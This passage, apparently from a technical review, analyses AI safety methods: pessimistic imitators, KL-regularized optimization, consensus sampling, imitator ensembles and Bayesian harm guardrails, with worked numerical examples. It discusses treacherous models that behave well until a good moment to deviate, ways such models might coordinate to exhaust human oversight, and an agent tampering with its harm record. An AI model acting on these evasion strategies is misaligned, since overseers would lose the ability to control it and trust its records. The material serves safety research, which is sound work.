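The 2022 bound on the number of questions the imitator asks is too loose to be a realistic estimate. Since α must be below the truth's prior weight w, the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. In February 2021, commenting on Michael Cohen's forum post about the imitator, Paul Christiano described a case in which the actual number would also be very large.

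Suppose there are N hypotheses about a person, one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. At one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the bad hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, one bad hypothesis predicts a wrong action and the rest predict the right one. The imitator can't tell these decisions apart, because one hypothesis disagrees with all the others every time, so it has to ask the person N times. A thousand hypotheses would require a thousand questions, whereas ten would be enough if each answer ruled out half of the hypotheses. The correct hypothesis has a prior weight w of 1/N, so the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w. Christiano thought that w for a model of a real person was probably below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

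Cohen accepted the conclusion but called the situation "pretty preposterous" in the real world. He argued that if the imitator next observes a paragraph of someone's writing, at least half of the hypotheses that outweigh the truth will fail to predict it. While this continues, the truth's relative weight grows exponentially and the number of questions depends on the logarithm of 1/w. The hard case can begin only when the remaining rivals can all predict the person. The important quantity is then the true model's weight relative to that of the treacherous models, which predict correctly until a good moment to deviate.

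Christiano wasn't reassured. He thought a treacherous model could be 100 bits shorter than the intended one. That gap would be tiny for models a trillion bits long, but it would leave room for around 2¹⁰⁰ treacherous models simpler than the intended one, because one could pad the shortest with arbitrary bits. If the padding did nothing, these models would all behave the same way, and a single answer from the demonstrator would refute them all. But the padding could also encode when to deviate, and 30 bits are enough to pick out one moment in a billion. The figure of 2¹⁰⁰ is therefore an extreme, but even a much smaller gap would require far more answers than people could give.

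Cohen replied that treacherous models would tend to choose the same steps, since some are far better opportunities than others, and a single question stops every model that deviates at that step. Spreading out their attempts would exhaust the people answering, but no individual model benefits from doing so. Christiano answered that a step that many models choose is a bad choice if the imitator is sure to ask there. He argued that if designers can ask a billion questions and face a billion competent treacherous models, they should expect to lose at least the value of the billionth-best opportunity for treachery.

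Cohen thought this got the order wrong, because the imitator doesn't have to guess which moments are dangerous. It queries the demonstrator whenever a leading model deviates, so with a small enough α no deviation succeeds. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger asked why the models couldn't coordinate. Cohen answered that they never interact, each gets only one chance, and a model that lets the others go first gains as much from their sacrifice as they do. He also cared about the long-run share of steps that require a query rather than the total number, so merely delaying treachery could count as success.

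These replies are about models with motives, but a hypothesis can also deviate at an arbitrary step for no reason. For every future step T, some program matches the demonstrator except at T. Suppose training has left the true hypothesis with nearly all the weight, and designers set α to one in a million to keep the chance of excluding it from the top set about that low. The top set could then include up to about a million such programs, each requiring a separate question to the demonstrator. If α had to be below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the top set would have room for one program for every step the system will ever take, and the system might have to ask at every step. So the method needs enough demonstrations beforehand to make a much larger α safe.

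Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a better algorithm in the same discussion for a simplified case with two actions, 0 and 1, and hypotheses that each predict one of them with certainty. The sketch assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ and that all the malign hypotheses together have at most ε. At each step, the system adds up, for each action, the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict it. The system acts if all the surviving hypotheses agree or if one action leads by more than ε, and otherwise it asks. A lead of more than ε is safe to follow because that action would still lead without the malign hypotheses.

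The system asks only when the two totals are close, so each early answer removes about half the surviving weight. After roughly log₂(1/ε) such answers, only about ε is left. Each later answer removes at least one hypothesis, and only about ε/δ of them can remain. If ε is one in a thousand and δ is one in 100,000, the total is about 10 + 100, or 110 questions. In Christiano's hard case, ε is close to 1 and δ is 1/N, so the estimate is still about N. In this sketch, the number of questions after the early ones depends on how much the malign hypotheses outweigh the truth, not on how small the truth's own weight is.

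Christiano agreed that this settled the number of questions for Bayesian predictors and deterministic people. For people who act partly at random, where treachery can consist of slight shifts in probability, he expected the number to be something like the square of ε/δ, or 10,000 in this example. Cohen was a little wary of extending the result this way, because probabilities that shrink toward zero can still have an infinite sum. Christiano also thought there was a significant probability that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make both versions unusable. Nobody in the discussion offered a way to measure the ratio.

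Later work reduces the dependence on w by giving up imitation. The agent of Ebtekar and Cohen, which fears a large negative reward −L, models its environment instead of its mentor and hands over control when its expected value falls to −1 or below. They prove that the expected number of these handovers is at most

L/(1 − γ) · ln(1/w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. With L = 1,000, γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, this is about 69 million steps, a tiny number compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But the guarantee against being the first to trigger an event requires L to grow exponentially with the event's description length. For an event that takes 30 bits to describe, L has to be at least around a billion, and the limit rises to about 74 trillion.

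Their agent also lets its mentors act at random times so it can learn from what they do. Under the schedule in their theorem, with the same γ, mentors would still be acting about 70 percent of the time after a million steps and about 4 percent of the time after a trillion.

### How far beyond the demonstrator the optimizer can go

A KL budget lets an optimizer outperform its demonstrator by doing reliably what the demonstrator does occasionally. If an engineer finds a good repair once in a thousand attempts, an optimizer that can recognize the repair could make it every time with a divergence of 6.9 nats. With a pessimistic base policy, the divergence depends on the lowest probability that any of the leading hypotheses assigns to the repair. If that probability is one in 100,000, the same repair uses 11.5 nats. A repair that no engineer would ever attempt is unavailable at any budget, however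 good it is.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that KL regularization strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behavior could limit what a superhuman system can achieve. They claim only to offer a route to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

How serious this limit is depends partly on whether ideas of normal behavior carry over to new situations as well as rewards do. LessWrong readers debated this question using chess and malaria as examples. The reader who thought rewards extrapolate further agreed there are limits to how much extrapolation anyone should want, but saw a lot of room for AI systems to reach "normal" ends by "abnormal" means.

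The pessimistic base policy removes many of those means. This matters less when an unusual plan consists of ordinary steps. A search for a malaria drug might need a million routine laboratory tests, each of which a chemist would readily order. But the history becomes more unusual as the plan proceeds, and eventually the leading hypotheses may make different predictions about what a chemist would do next. The optimizer then has to ask a person, who may understand the situation less well than it does, and a cautious answer would be safe but could end the plan.

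Without the KL constraint, Ebtekar and Cohen's agent maximizes expected reward at nearly all times once it has learned enough, but they concede that it still can't tell good novelty from bad. It may also be unable to achieve outcomes that require superhuman performance its mentors can't reach. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, provided that formal verification can establish that those mentors are safe.

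### Obstacles to building it

Cohen and colleagues call the lack of a practical pessimistic imitator the biggest limitation of their 2024 paper. Restricting the hypotheses to programs that run in linear time makes the imitator computable in principle, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda point out, but there are still far too many programs to compare. The 2024 paper therefore has no experiment with a pessimistic base policy. Cohen and colleagues know of no leading language model trained this way and hope their results will motivate a major industry effort to build one.

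Efficient learning methods make the difficulty worse. Christiano noted that they would probably run one hypothesis most of the time rather than all of them. A system that had to keep checking up to ε/δ hypotheses could need up to ε/δ times as much compute, even if it rarely asked a question.

Realizability matters here because Theorem 4 needs the demonstrator's exact policy in the top set. If the set contains only a good approximation, the same proof shows that the optimizer stays within b nats of the approximation. Suppose the approximation errs slightly, giving a one-in-a-million chance to a harmful act that the demonstrator would never commit. With a budget of 10 nats, an optimizer could then commit the act in as many as 76 percent of episodes. Only the other hypotheses in the top set could prevent this, by giving the act an even lower probability.

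Help also has to arrive in time. If a plant needs a decision within seconds, waiting for help has consequences too, so the designers need a default response, such as shutting down, that is safe even in situations they haven't foreseen. Kosoy's sketch assumes that asking never makes a safe situation unsafe, which Kosoy said "can and should be questioned". Christiano worried about many systems failing together. If thousands of copies meet the same surprise at once, they may all stop and wait, and their human helpers would get all the questions together.

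## Sampling where several models agree

Using a few existing models and answering only where enough of them agree requires less computation than the pessimistic imitator. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025; revised 2026) describes a method that needs only samples of each model's output and the probability each model gives to any particular output. Ordinary language models provide both. The method compares probabilities because inspecting an answer can completely miss some harms, such as a security hole planted in a long program.

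### How consensus sampling works

The designers have k models and assume that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. They also choose a maximum number of rounds, R. For each prompt, the algorithm does the following:

1. It picks one of the k models at random and draws a complete output from it.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the k models gives this output.
3. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the mean of all k.
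4. If it rejects the output, it starts again. After R rejections it abstains.

Suppose s is 2 and three models assign probabilities of 2, 4 and 30 percent to an output. The two lowest average 3 percent and all three average 12 percent, so the algorithm accepts the output with probability 3/12, or 25 percent. If the third model had given it 3 percent, the chance of acceptance would be 2.5/3, or 83 percent. If two of the models gave it zero, the algorithm would never accept it, even if the third gave it a high probability.

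### The limit on risk

A model's risk is the probability that it produces an unsafe output. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of consensus sampling is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The designers don't have to define "unsafe", because the result holds for any set of unsafe outputs.

In each round, the chance of drawing a particular output is the mean of the probabilities the k models give it. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance leaves the mean of the s lowest, which is 12% · 25% = 3% in the example. The s safest models have at least this mean for that output, because no s models can have a lower one. Summing over all unsafe outputs shows that a round returns something unsafe with probability at most the average risk of the s safest models. There are at most R rounds, so the total risk is at most R times that average.

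If two of three models each have a risk of one in a million and R is 10, the combined risk is at most one in 100,000, even if the third model produces only unsafe outputs. The bound does not help if all three models have learned the same bad behavior.

### How often it abstains

Each round succeeds with probability Z, which is calculated by averaging the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to each possible output, then summing these averages over all outputs. The algorithm abstains if all R rounds fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R.

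Z depends on how much the models overlap. The overlap of a group of models is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any model in the group gives the output. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models with no outputs in common. If more than half of the models are safe, Z is at least the overlap of any k − s + 1 safe models, divided by s. Such a group leaves out only s − 1 models, so for each output it must include at least one of the s models that give that output the lowest probabilities. The group's minimum is therefore no higher than the sth lowest probability, and the mean of the s lowest probabilities is at least the sth lowest divided by s.

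With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1. The algorithm then abstains at most 35 percent of the time with 10 rounds and at most 0.5 percent with 50. More rounds weaken the risk bound, but only up to a point, because the risk also can't exceed the safest models' average risk divided by Z, which here is at most ten times that average however many rounds there are. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for given models, no method that abstains less often can guarantee as small a multiple of the risk.

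### Two experiments and a version that never abstains

Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm on artificial distributions, two safe and one unsafe, with 20,000 trials per setting. The unsafe rate fell as unsafe outputs became rarer under the safe distributions, and raising R from 1 to 5 made the algorithm abstain less often.

Another experiment used an image generator with 30 prompts, two ordinary sources and one unsafe source. Picking a source at random gives an unsafe image a third of the time, while consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one.

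| Rounds | Unsafe | Abstained | Abstention expected from Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 37% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 23% | 25% |
| 3 | 0% | 10% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 6% |

The values in the last column follow from the setup. Both ordinary sources were the same model, and the unsafe source gave probability 1 to its own image and 0 to everything else. For an ordinary image with probability p, the two lowest probabilities are 0 and p, so Z is about one half. The results match this value within the error expected from 30 prompts. Kalai and colleagues call the experiment a sanity check, and its conditions were favorable, since separately trained models would overlap much less than two copies of the same model.

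*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version that always answers. After R rejections, it takes up to s of the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models assign to it, and it returns the output with the largest sum. The paper reports that the "safe rate" rose from 20 to 83 percent when unsafe models were in the minority. But this rate is the share of prompts that end with an answer from a safe model, so every abstention counts as a failure. The original algorithm abstained on 71.8 percent of prompts, which leaves 7.8 percent with an answer from an unsafe model. The new version returned an answer from an unsafe model on 17.1 percent.

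The new version looks better if we count only the answers given, since 17 percent of them came from unsafe models, compared with 28 percent for the original. Which comparison matters depends on how much worse an unsafe answer is than no answer. For the catastrophes that motivate KL regularization, abstaining is usually much better than giving an unsafe answer.

The image experiment shows how the new rule can fail. With two rounds, both rejected images are candidates for the final answer, and an image to which the unsafe source gives probability 1 is always chosen. By the arithmetic above, this would happen on about 22 percent of prompts. With four rounds, it would happen on about 4 percent, because ordinary images come closer to acceptance and usually fill both candidate places.

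### Differences from the pessimistic imitator

For each action, the pessimistic imitator takes the lowest probability assigned by any of the hypotheses it is considering about one demonstrator, and the demonstrator's answers change which hypotheses it considers. Consensus sampling uses the lowest probabilities that a fixed list of models assigns to a complete output. It does not learn from abstaining, so it will probably abstain again on the same prompt.

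In exchange, consensus sampling doesn't need realizability. No model has to match a demonstrator exactly, as long as s of them rarely produce anything unsafe. This assumption is more believable for real systems, but designers have no general way to check s, and models trained on similar text may well share their faults.

The guarantees also cover different periods. Consensus sampling bounds the risk for each prompt, and the bounds add up over many prompts. If the safest models average a risk of one in a billion per prompt and R is 10, the bound for a million prompts is 1 percent. These bounds don't cover harm that several individually harmless answers cause together. The pessimistic imitator's guarantee covers its whole lifetime, but it is strong only for actions that the demonstrator would never take.

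### A base policy made from the lowest probabilities

With s = 1 and a single round, Kalai and colleagues' consensus sampling algorithm returns each output with the lowest probability that any of the k models gives it, and otherwise abstains. It therefore resembles the pessimistic imitator but is small and computable, and one can work out what would happen if an optimizer were regularized toward it. Kalai and colleagues did not propose using it as a base policy for KL regularization, and their algorithm samples answers without optimizing any reward.

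The reasoning behind Theorem 4 also applies here. The base policy gives each output at most the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, so an optimizer within b nats of the base policy is within b nats of every model, including the safest. The designers don't need to know which model is safest. With R rounds, the base policy's probability for an output can be up to R times that lowest probability, so the limit becomes b + ln R.

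Suppose three models of the chemical plant's operator give plan x probabilities of one in a thousand, one in a million and one in a billion. Always following x requires a KL divergence of 8.0 nats from the base policy if that policy is the models' average, and 20.7 nats if it is their minimum. Even with the minimum, a budget of 10 nats would let an optimizer follow x in about half of all episodes.

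The difference is larger under a KL penalty. With β at 0.1 and one extra unit of reward for x, the optimizer follows x 88 percent of the time if its base policy is the average and 0.002 percent of the time if it is the minimum. With two extra units, the optimizer follows x about a third of the time even with the minimum as its base policy.

This protection depends on the models making different mistakes. If the three models were Bayesian imitators with the same hypotheses and the same record, each would give x a probability of 1/1024 at the alarm. The minimum would also be 1/1024, and the optimizer could follow x with the same KL divergence as before, 6.93 nats. Kalai and colleagues also note that when s = 1, one adversarial model could force the algorithm to abstain every time by giving zero probability to whatever the others would write.

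### Low overlap on long texts

Small differences in style can make two harmless models almost disjoint over a long text. Suppose a text involves 1,000 independent choices between two equally good wordings, and one model picks the first wording 60% of the time while the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 at each choice but at most about 1.4 in a billion over the whole text, so consensus sampling would abstain almost every time, even with a million rounds.

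If the minimum served as a base policy, any optimizer that always answered would have a KL divergence of at least 20.4 nats from it, even if it just copied one of the models. A designer would have to allow a larger KL budget to get any text at all, and 25 nats would be enough for a short harmful plan to which the minimum assigns a probability of one in a billion. Taking the minimum at each word, as the pessimistic imitator would, raises the 20.4 nats to 223.

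Real models may overlap more than this, because their choices aren't independent. Kalai and colleagues point out that a good language model tends to continue the punctuation style already used in a text. If the two models differed only in their probabilities for the first choice and then both continued in the chosen style, their overlap would stay at 0.8. But Kalai and colleagues also report that earlier experiments on copyright protection found very little overlap even between language models trained by the same method.

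They suggest several ways to increase overlap. One is to use the method for short, tightly specified answers, such as yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. Another is to have a small model, which is less likely to conceal anything, write the answer using hints from large models. A designer can also multiply every acceptance probability by 2^L, capping the result at 1, but this also multiplies the risk bound by 2^L. Making up for an overlap of 1.4 in a billion would take an L of about 29, which weakens the bound by a factor of about 500 million.

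### Ensembles of imitators

Another way to measure agreement is to train several imitators on different random resamples of the same demonstrations. Brantley, Sun and Henaff (2020) did this in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* and treated the variance of the imitators' predictions as a cost. They then used reinforcement learning to steer the agent back toward situations where the imitators agreed. If the demonstrator's policy is among those the agent can learn, and the imitators disagree strongly enough away from the data, the agent's total error grows in proportion to the length of the task, whereas with plain imitation it can grow with the square of the length.

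Disagreement is hard to use as an alarm because a good threshold is difficult to choose in advance, according to *CubeDAgger* (2025), which trains robots with an expert available to correct them. It instead controls the ensemble's disagreement during training. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (Petrazzini and Antonelo, 2026) applied the 2020 method to a car-racing game with an ensemble of five networks. With a single demonstration, the best version of the agent saved during training scored 61 or 112 percent higher than plain imitation, depending on which expert supplied the demonstration. With 20 demonstrations, it scored 6 percent higher or 7 percent lower.

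These gains didn't last. In one case the average score fell from 802 at its peak to 218 at the end of training, and larger ensembles and wider networks didn't prevent the decline. For one type of agent, the five networks often agreed even when the car was driving badly or leaving the track, so the agent kept receiving nearly the maximum reward for staying in familiar situations. Petrazzini and Antonelo ran each setup only once and picked the best version using the true game score, which a designer with a faulty reward wouldn't have.

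False agreement is the main danger for a pessimistic base policy. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble may be a step toward approximating the top set. But where catastrophes are possible, they are reluctant to endorse one without a strong argument that it covers every relevant mode (cluster of plausible hypotheses) of the posterior. If the correct cluster holds 10 percent of the posterior weight, and each network independently has a 10 percent chance of landing in it, all five networks in an ensemble will miss it 59 percent of the time. Bringing that below 1 percent would take 44 networks, or about 4,600 if the cluster held a tenth of a percent of the weight. Networks trained on the same data by the same method may vary less than this calculation assumes.

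### Pessimism about harm

Designers can also apply the same caution to a prediction of harm and leave the base policy unchanged. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024; published at UAI 2025) considers hypotheses about how the world works, each of which gives a probability that a proposed action causes harm. Its method selects a top set of hypotheses by the pessimistic imitator's rule and uses the highest probability of harm that any of them gives. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, then with probability at least 1 − α/w this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm at every step. A guardrail then blocks any action whose estimate exceeds a threshold.

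Suppose one hypothesis has 99 percent of the weight and puts the chance that plan x destroys the plant at 0.1 percent, while another has the remaining 1 percent and puts it at 90 percent. The weighted average is about 1 percent, so a guardrail that uses the average and has a threshold of 5 percent would allow x. If α is 1 percent or less, the top set includes the second hypothesis, so a guardrail that uses the highest estimate in that set would block x.

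This approach could allow a harmless repair that no engineer would ever attempt, which a pessimistic base policy would rule out. But it needs information about what counts as harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave the source of that information to future work. They also consider an agent that tampers with the record of harm. The hypotheses "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" make the same predictions until the recording fails, so a small enough α keeps both in the top set. If tampering counts as harm under the "harm occurred" hypothesis, the guardrail can block even the first attempt to tamper.

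Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simulated game with ten actions, where a reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the episode. With α near zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so explosions were few and rewards were low. With α near 1, explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging the hypotheses, sometimes with more explosions and less reward. The guardrail's threshold also applies to each action separately. If every action had a 10 percent chance of causing an explosion, a 25-action episode would have a 93 percent chance of at least one.

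They consider the top set much harder to approximate than the posterior. An agent might also learn to find actions that a neural harm estimator wrongly rates as safe, which would repeat the original problem of optimizing against an imperfect score.

### Attempts to train a pessimistic base model

As of late 2026, no one seems to have published a trained model that serves as a pessimistic base policy. Two papers use pessimism for other purposes. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses the most pessimistic members of an ensemble of world-models to estimate the value of actions. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026) uses "pessimistic policy optimization" to learn from an expert's feedback on samples from an ordinary base policy.

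*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) changes the base policy itself, but in the opposite direction. It aims to give every action at least a fixed fraction of the demonstrator's probability, whereas a pessimistic imitator gives every action at most the demonstrator's probability. The aim is to help later reinforcement learning, which can't learn from actions it never tries. If a demonstrator takes a useful action 1 percent of the time and the record contains 50 choices, the action has a 61 percent chance of never appearing, in which case an imitator that copies observed frequencies will never take it. The method makes the policy more random where demonstrations are sparse, and it made later reinforcement learning more effective on simulated and real robots. With a faulty reward, this added randomness would weaken the KL penalty, as it would with the Gaussian-process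 imitators of Rudner and colleagues.
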